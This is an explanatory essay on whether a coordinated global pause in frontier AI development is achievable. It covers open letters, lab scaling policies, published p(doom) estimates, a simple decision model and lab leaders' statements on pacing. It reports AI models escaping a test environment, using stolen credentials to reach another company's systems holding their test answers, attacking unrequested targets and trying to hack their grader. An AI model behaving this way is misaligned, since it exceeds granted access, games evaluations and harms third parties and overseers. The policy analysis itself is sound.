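# Whether a coordinated global AI pause is achievable, and how far that question divides pause advocates from frontier AI builders

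## What would a coordinated global AI pause be?

A coordinated global AI pause would be an agreement under which all the leading AI developers, including at least those of the United States and China, stop trying to make their most capable models more capable. People would continue to use existing models, and research on making them safe would continue. No such pause has happened. Pause advocates want one because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Many of the people who build advanced AI continue to do so even though they say they share this fear.

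*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. In March 2023 the term applied to GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, but by July 2026 OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6. People in the field call the few companies working at this level "labs". The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

One reason the group is so small is the cost of *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run a model. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) notes that developers have made models more capable largely by using more compute, more data and bigger models, and that new abilities can appear along the way that nobody intended or predicted. Compute matters to anyone designing a pause because it is physical. A government can track chips and refuse to export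 them, which it cannot easily do with ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, in which there was at least some agreement that a working pause would rest on controls of this kind. But training methods improve every year, so the same amount of compute produces increasingly capable models.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains, for a general audience, two ideas behind much of the fear. *Misalignment* is the risk that a system's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that show only once the system has more ability or freedom. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems take over designing their successors, so that each generation may build the next faster than people could. Together, they would produce a system that improves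 quickly and whose aims nobody has managed to check. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a small real case of misbehaviour in which two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which held the answers to their test.

Builders and critics share this concern. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed it, and two years later they signed a call for a ban on superintelligence.

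### From a six-month request to an open-ended prohibition

The public debate about pausing AI grew quickly after the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

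In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run to judge whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4." The proposed pause did not cover existing products or most AI research. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

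No lab stopped. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to halt them. After a year, Aguirre (2024), another of the institute's leaders, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

This is weak evidence about a coordinated pause, because nobody tried one. The letter bound no company, and no government took up the fallback. Support was also weaker than the signature count suggests. The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find one participant willing to defend the six-month version, which Astral Codex Ten describes as a compromise that people had signed in order to back something else. Most people thought the labs needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Another problem was *compute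 overhang*. Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends developers can advance in one large jump instead of in smaller steps, with time to find faults at each.

The institute's next major petition on the subject, the Statement on Superintelligence, set conditions instead of a time limit. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports building it, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's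 national security adviser Susan Rice, and their number later passed 134,000.

The signatories describe the statement differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, presented it as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell said that it was not a ban, or "even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text, which sets no end date but does set conditions for lifting the restriction. The statement does not specify who would judge whether those conditions are met, how compliance would be checked, or at what point ordinary frontier work becomes the development of superintelligence.

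### What people mean by a pause

The smallest version of a pause is a promise by one company, which leaves its rivals free to continue. Anthropic made a prominent one in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy's if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) later described them, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a set level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment until it could.

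Anthropic's promise to pause also had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the clause at first covered only an "extreme emergency" but later allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same level without equivalent protection. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, arguing that a company that slows alone may fall behind less responsible ones. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause. Nolan reports that OpenAI has made a similar pledge to halt development at the "critical" tier of its safety policy until it can build better controls.

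A national pause stops every developer under one government's law from training models above some limit. Smaller models and existing products are unaffected, as is all development abroad. Unless the government lifts it sooner, such a pause tends to end when foreign rivals catch up. Astral Codex Ten argues that if the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, a Western pause of just under two years allows the most safety research without giving up the lead. But nobody knows how close the danger is, or exactly how long the lead is. Halting releases is a different and weaker measure. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, but a company can withhold a model from customers and keep training its successor.

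Under a treaty, governments bind each other, and each then binds the companies on its territory. This is a coordinated pause in the full sense if both the United States and China join. In the version the 2023 debaters had in mind, governments would ban models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would stay legal or be reviewed by a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Member states would monitor high-performance chips within their borders and deny them to countries that didn't join.

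Supporters of a treaty disagree most about when a pause should end. David Manheim, one of the debaters, suggested an agency to monitor new frontier models for signs of danger. A pause could end once that agency was in place. Another debater, Rob Bensinger, defended a total stop, which might last decades. The 2025 statement makes a pause's end depend on scientists and the public. Pause advocates have since drafted their own treaty text.

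Developers could also agree to keep working until a warning sign appears. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to create biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. All of them hold back the release of such models, restrict access to those already in use, and publish no related research. Unrelated work continues, and the failed model's developer isolates it, studies it, and tries to make it safer. The paused work resumes only when the developers concerned meet certain safety thresholds.

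A coordinated pause can rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or law, and who is bound depends on which of these is used. Competition law is an obstacle where rivals agree among themselves to stop.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. When a pause would start depends on what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous, which Alaga and Schuett leave open, and Anthropic's later experience suggests this is hard to settle. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Evidence this slow and inconclusive is a poor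 basis for deciding when to pause a whole industry.

*Pacing* slows the growth of capabilities without halting it. Developers would keep building, but slowly enough to leave time for safety work and outside checks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, state legislators called on all frontier labs to set up a pacing framework by mutual agreement, and to work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. Support for pacing does not imply support for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the July signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Pacing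 still shares the central difficulty of a pause, because a lab that slows down while its rivals do not also loses ground, though more gradually.

### Agreement, verification and durability

Whether a coordinated pause is feasible is really three questions. Governments have to agree to it, each has to be able to check that the others are complying, and the arrangement has to last long enough to lower the risk. The chance of all three is a product:

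feasibility = P(agreement) × P(verification, given agreement) × P(durability, given both)

Suppose one person puts agreement at 5% and the other two factors at 90% each, while another puts durability at 5% and the rest at 90%. Both get about 4%, and both may call a pause "impossible". But if Washington and Beijing start serious talks, the first person ought to change her mind, while the second has little reason to. The factors also affect one another, because a government that cannot check whether its rival is complying has less reason to sign.

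Doubts about agreement usually begin with the collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each party believes its own interest lies in defecting. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies this idea to the labs. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe argued that a pause could not happen, citing the many countries that built nuclear weapons. Manheim answered that some arms treaties had worked and that fewer countries have the bomb than would have it without them. He also cited the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. He later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, but he still did not think it needed a string of improbable events.

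Verification means justified confidence that nobody is carrying out a forbidden training run. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the same debate, expected developers to evade one by renting hardware in countries outside it, or by building models that technically stayed under the legal limit but used their size more efficiently. Someone can accept that every government would sign and still think a pause hopeless for these reasons.

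In December 2026, Amodei said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he questioned whether it could last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). Any limit on compute weakens over time because, as chips and training methods improve, developers need less computing power to build a dangerous model. Eventually, perhaps, a laptop would be enough. Matthew Barnett raised the opposite worry in 2023, that a pause meant to be short might never end, as has happened with other supposedly temporary moratoria. How long a pause must last depends on its purpose. A six-month pause might be fairly easy to maintain but achieve almost nothing, while one that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe could run for decades.

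After the debate, Manheim was convinced that pause advocates and frontier builders differed mostly in their predictions and little in their values. They may disagree mainly about whether the leading powers could agree on a pause, verify it and keep to it. If so, better evidence on those points should bring them closer together. Or they may disagree even about a pause that everyone expected to work, because they differ on how dangerous AI is, what the extra time would achieve, or who should be trusted to build AI.

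## How can the same estimate of risk lead to opposite strategies?

Two people can both sincerely believe that AI has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one campaigns to stop its development and the other runs a company that develops it. The 25% is usually an estimate of the risk on the current path. To choose between building and stopping, each also has to judge how much a pause would lower the risk, how likely an attempt at one is to succeed, and how much worse things would be if careful developers stood aside and the attempt failed.

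### How far apart are the published estimates?

Researchers and executives often give a *p(doom)*, their guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Asked for his number in a September 2025 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, wrote in a post that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10% (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). The two figures are compatible, since extinction within ten years is only one of the ways things could go badly.

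A person's estimate of AI risk can double depending on how the question is worded. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. Both numbers appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website. The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want AI development stopped.

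| Person | Position | Year | Estimate | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment lead at Anthropic | 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Head of the company behind Grok | 2025 | Up to 20% | P(doom) | Axios |
| Victoria Krakovna | Google DeepMind researcher, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | 2023 | About 20% | She dies from AI before 2100 | If Anyone Builds It |
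| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence | 2026 | 10–20% | P(doom) | Scribner |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the same call | 2023 | About 20% | "It turns out catastrophic" | If Anyone Builds It |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former OpenAI employee, head of the AI Futures Project | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom" | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Over 80% | P(doom) | If Anyone Builds It |

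Amodei's 25% estimate is slightly higher than the latest figure from Hinton and the 2023 figure from Bengio, two of the best-known scientists who want superintelligence prohibited. Krakovna, who works for a frontier lab and helped found the institute that asked for the 2023 pause, gives a number close to theirs. The estimate from Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, is a little higher. In October 2026 he put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three and asked companies to slow their largest training runs, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

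Kokotajlo's and Hendrycks's estimates are far above this group's. Yudkowsky and Soares publish no figure, but theirs would probably be higher still. Their central claim is that if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone dies. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes the opening of that claim. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their reasoning, which is that people lose control of superhuman AI by default. The book's website says that Yudkowsky is less than "99.999" percent confident, a level of certainty it calls insane. Their conditional claim doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to build superintelligence, so it can't go in the table beside an overall p(doom).

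All these numbers are rough. Hinton, who put his own estimate above 50% in 2024, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess". Hendrycks raised his from about 20% to over 80% in two years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing the figures directly, because conditions and time spans differ. These are good reasons not to plan around any of the numbers, but the numbers are still evidence of what the people who give them believe. They suggest that the best-known builders and several of their best-known critics are about equally worried.

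Changes in worry don't predict changes in strategy very well either. Bengio said in January 2026 that his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*. His optimism is about the safer kind of AI that his non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build. Nine months later he told employees who prioritise safety to quit the frontier labs. Christiano had long expected AI to develop gradually and turn out safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, and said in the same announcement that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

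Yudkowsky and Soares have a different objection to p(doom), which is that a single figure doesn't show the reasoning behind it. A person may give a high number because she thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because she thinks it can but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society.

### A model of the choice

The model below does this in the simplest possible way. It is only an illustration: neither camp has proposed it, and the numbers are invented. Take a careful builder, meaning a company that thinks the risk is serious and works to reduce it. It can carry on, or it can give up its position in the race in order to help bring about a coordinated pause. Four quantities matter:

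- r_B is the risk of catastrophe if careful builders carry on.
- r_P is the risk if a coordinated pause holds.
- r_F is the risk if careful builders give up their position and the pause fails.
- q is the pause's feasibility, the chance that the attempt produces a pause that holds.

If the builders carry on, the risk is r_B. If they try for a pause, they get r_P with probability q and r_F the rest of the time, so the risk is:

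q × r_P + (1 − q) × r_F

Trying is the safer choice when this is less than r_B. Collecting the terms that contain q gives:

r_F − q × (r_F − r_P) < r_B

Moving r_B to the left and the term with q to the right gives:

r_F − r_B < q × (r_F − r_P)

A failed attempt leaves more risk than a successful pause, so r_F − r_P is positive and both sides can be divided by it:

q > (r_F − r_B) / (r_F − r_P)

Attempting a pause breaks even when its chance of success equals the extra risk from a failed attempt, divided by the sum of that extra risk and the reduction in risk from a successful pause. In the same way, someone who stakes 10 to win 20 breaks even with a one-in-three chance of winning.

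Suppose that r_B is 25%, r_P is 5% and r_F is 35%. The threshold is then (35 − 25) / (35 − 5), or one third. A person who puts q at 10% expects a 32% risk from trying for a pause (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 35%), which is worse than 25%, so she keeps building. A person who puts q at 50% expects a 20% risk, so she tries for the pause. They agree on all three risks, including the 25% that an interviewer would ask them about, and differ only on feasibility.

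A higher r_B doesn't automatically favour a pause. If all three risks double, to 50%, 10% and 70%, the threshold is still one third. The threshold does fall for people who are nearly certain of disaster, because no risk can exceed 100%. For someone who puts r_B at 95%, trying for a pause can add at most five percentage points of risk. If she puts r_P at 5%, she should try whenever q is above about 5%. Very high estimates therefore explain part of the split, but they can't explain why Amodei and Hinton disagree.

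The gain from a pause also matters, and Amodei's view of it has changed. In September 2026 he wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On that view, r_P in the model would have been barely below r_B in 2023. If r_P were 24% and the other numbers were unchanged, the threshold would be 91%. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

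Builders can also try to lower r_B without a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that careful training and testing can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei had already called the odds good if people act decisively in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If careful building could cut r_B from 25% to 15%, while r_P and r_F stayed at 5% and 35%, a pause would reduce risk by less and q would have to exceed two thirds.

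### What would a failed attempt cost?

People who agree about feasibility can still disagree about whether to try. Suppose two people both put q at 20%, r_B at 25% and r_P at 5%. The first thinks r_F is 35%, so trying would raise the risk to 29%, and she keeps building. The second thinks careful builders make less difference and puts r_F at 27%. Her threshold is (27 − 25) / (27 − 5), about 9%, and trying would lower the risk to 22.6%. News about the prospects for a treaty wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about how much careful builders reduce the risk.

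Amodei bases his case for a high r_F on what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and it competes for staff by being careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He also expects carefully built AI to help defend against AI that others build carelessly. On this view, Anthropic makes the whole industry safer and has more influence when it leads.

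A company that paused could soon lose that position. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, a company that stopped for six months while governments negotiated could fall from first place to last.

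Bengio doesn't accept that this would matter much. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he rejects both the argument that America must get there before China and each company's belief that it must get there before its rivals, because he says neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, r_F is close to r_B and a failed attempt adds little risk.

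r_F could even be lower than r_B. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which is in tension with its good influence. If the harm from speeding up the field outweighed the good from that influence, careful builders would lower the risk by leaving the race, even with no chance of a pause. Nobody has measured either effect, so people's estimates of r_F depend largely on how much they trust the companies.

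### Can builders ask for a treaty and keep building?

So far we have assumed that trying for a pause means giving up the builder's position. But a company can lobby for a treaty, and a government can negotiate one, while development continues. If the talks fail, they end up roughly where they would have been anyway. Then r_F is about the same as r_B, the threshold is close to zero, and almost any q justifies seeking a treaty. Even at a q of 2%, the risk falls slightly, from 25% to 24.6%.

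Amodei follows this approach for pacing. The third step of his September plan is for the United States and other democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, and Anthropic continues to train models in the meantime. If a coordinated pause is unlikely, then, that is a good reason for a company not to stop alone, but a poor reason not to ask governments for one. Someone who won't ask must think that asking would do harm, such as damaging their credibility, or that a pause would be bad even if it worked.

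Rivals may not believe a company or country that calls for restraint while racing ahead, so q may depend on what people do. Suppose that asking for restraint while building has a 5% chance of success, which leaves the risk at 24%. With the original r_F of 35%, stopping first would lower the risk further only if it raised q above about 37%. Public alarm could also raise q. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it.

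### What if a successful pause does harm?

The model has treated catastrophe as the only thing that matters. A pause that works would still delay new medicines and other benefits, and governments might abuse the powers they need to enforce it. Call this cost d, and measure it by the extra risk of catastrophe that a person would accept to avoid it. Replacing r_P with r_P + d gives:

q > (r_F − r_B) / (r_F − r_P − d)

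With the original numbers and a d of 10 points, the threshold rises from one third to one half. With a d of 20 points, it is (35 − 25) / (35 − 5 − 20), or 100%. Even a pause that was certain to hold would then be no better than carrying on, since 5% plus 20 points equals the 25% that the builders already face. For a person with these views, better verification or more cooperation from Beijing would not make a pause the better choice.

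Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and his reasons correspond to different parts of the model. His fear that authoritarian states would build AI first is a reason to think r_F is high. His belief that AI can be built safely lowers r_B, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The benefits he expects go into d. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

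Bengio writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this means he would accept no extra risk in exchange for faster benefits, so his d is zero and he should welcome any pause that holds and lowers the risk at all. Yudkowsky and Soares's website comes close to this position, arguing that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the field. That is a judgement about what the whole world should do, and a company that shares it still has to consider whether the others would stop too.

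Evidence of danger could outweigh even a large d. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that there was a decent chance much stronger action would eventually be warranted, but that this would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. If such evidence raised r_B to 45% and r_F to 55%, while r_P stayed at 5% and d at 20 points, the threshold would fall from 100% to about 33%.

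## What have the leaders of frontier labs said about pausing?

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of the leading labs published on 28 July 2026, is the statement about slowing down that most frontier builders have signed. Its only request is that the US government support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI systems that automate AI research.

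The blogger thezvi reprinted the full open letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow all frontier AI development at once.

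The signatories asked for those means, not for a slowdown. Nolan describes the tools as something to use "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger thezvi thinks this distinction was one reason so many people signed. The drafters also wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause or shutdown, and didn't spell out the worst dangers. People could sign without agreeing on how bad things were or whether the time to act had come.

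### Who signed, and what did they want?

Reuters reported more than 1,100 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list saved that evening by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134, of whom 267 withheld their names. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported that the number had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

Many of the signatories were senior. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's signatories included its chief strategy officer and its vice-president for safety and alignment, and Meta's included its chief scientist. Amodei is the only one of the four labs' chief executives among the key signatories that thezvi lists. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence.

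Andrew Trask compared the number of early signatures from each company with its number of employees on LinkedIn. By his count, which thezvi quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees had not signed, but that is weak evidence that they disagreed with the letter.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI might someday speed up the development of new models so much that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to contribute to a US government-led effort to develop the tools for doing so, alongside other labs and open-source developers. Anthropic described the need as current, saying that its own research on recursive self-improvement already pointed to it.

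The signatories' comments differ much more than the letter suggests:

- Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so people must coordinate a slowdown in order to survive.
- Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted to build trust and infrastructure now in case the world urgently needs a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".
- Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one.
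- An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight against a permanent pause.

The leaders of frontier labs do not all support a pause, but they agree that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and that somebody should work out how companies and countries could slow down together.

Nate Soares, who wants AI development stopped, called the letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also asked what the extra time was for. The signatories mention security measures and stronger oversight, but Soares doubts that either could contain a superintelligence that improves itself. Enforcing a slowdown perfectly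 wouldn't resolve that objection, which is about what people would do with the time.

### Why did Amodei change his mind?

In January 2026 Amodei thought that slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on without limit if democracies held back. Puel (2026) recalls this in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, introducing a French translation of Amodei's September essay, and calls the essay a shift. Anthropic had begun to shift by 4 June, when it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own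 successors without meaningful human oversight.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. One of the two reasons he gives for now wanting to slow the growth of capabilities is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. He attributes this mainly to recursive self-improvement, which he thinks developers should pursue very carefully, "if at all".

His other reason is the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Similar but less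 severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he doesn't treat this one as a single company's failure.

Amodei became more willing to slow down because he thought the danger was closer and the extra time more useful. He thinks researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, but he calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Neither of his reasons for slowing down concerns whether China would sign a treaty or whether anyone could enforce it.

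### What is in the September plan?

Amodei proposes three steps, which he says people need not take strictly in order. He also expects some to be much harder than others.

Embedded evaluators come first because a company can admit them without anyone else's agreement. These outside specialists, from organisations such as the AI evaluation group METR, would have continuing access like that of employees. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. In November, Amodei wrote that evaluators had begun work and that a White House accord had since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

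Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI also said when he signed the July letter, mentioning antitrust law.

Amodei's last step, global coordination, is the closest to a coordinated pause. He wants the United States and other democracies to seek whatever cooperation they can get from authoritarian governments, without underestimating how hard it would be to check that everyone complied. He asks governments only to make an attempt, and the aim would be pacing rather than a halt.

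In November Amodei restated this step as the United States seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic would have Washington ask Beijing for cooperation while refusing to sell it advanced chips. Critics see a contradiction in this. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, welcomes the evaluators but argues that Amodei's recommendations inflame tensions with the country whose help America most needs. In a CBS News interview that September, Amodei called his own position on China "hawkish". According to Shultz, the only agreement Amodei thought the two countries could probably reach was a ban on using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism.

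### How much slower would the labs go?

In a passage that Shultz quotes, Amodei says that any slowdown by American companies under the September plan should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead and run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided an alignment failure, he fears, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls this argument "more asserted than demonstrated", though he agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

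How long American labs can slow down before losing their lead depends on how much they slow and how fast Chinese labs advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American labs are six months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop completely, their lead is gone in six months. If they go at half speed, they lose half a month of it every month, so it lasts a year. If something also holds the Chinese labs to three-quarters of their normal speed, the Americans lose only a quarter of a month every month, and the lead lasts two years.

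This is why the plan to slow down at home includes measures to slow China. Amodei recommends denying China AI chips and the equipment to make them. He also wants tighter security at American labs and a crackdown on unauthorised *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Shultz considers distillation a commercial problem rather than a national security threat. These measures allow time for pacing only if they work, and they do nothing to persuade Beijing to slow down voluntarily.

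In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier. Anthropic voluntarily took what he called a first small step towards a speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

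In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the labs to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the November essay, he raised the proposed speed from 50 to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that a self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

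The wait may delay progress by even less than that, because the company's researchers can keep working during it with the help of older models. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, and a law could require a longer one. But two weeks per model, which is how much Anthropic will slow down by itself, is far short of a pause.

### What did Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree to?

Sam Altman replied to the September essay the day it appeared. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier", which he said had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would admit them too. That is a real commitment, but it covers the part of the plan that requires the least from a company's rivals. In the words Reece quotes, Altman did not offer to limit the speed of OpenAI's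 work, and he did not mention China or a pause.

Musk also supported the essay that day, according to Puel. His company had been missing from the July letter, so this widened the apparent agreement among the labs. But praising the essay doesn't commit him to any of its three proposals, two of which need other people's cooperation.

Demis Hassabis's position is harder to determine. Senior people at Google DeepMind signed the July letter, and Shultz says the September essay apparently started a dialogue among Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, who are not fond of one another. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was trying to join. The leaders need to talk in order to coordinate, but talking alone commits Hassabis to less than Altman committed to with his promise about evaluators.

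ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported on 16 September that Amodei and Altman agreed AI development needed to slow down, but its headline added that doing so was harder. Within a week, the heads of the two best-known labs had both endorsed slowing down, but neither had proposed stopping.

### Would any of them pause alone?

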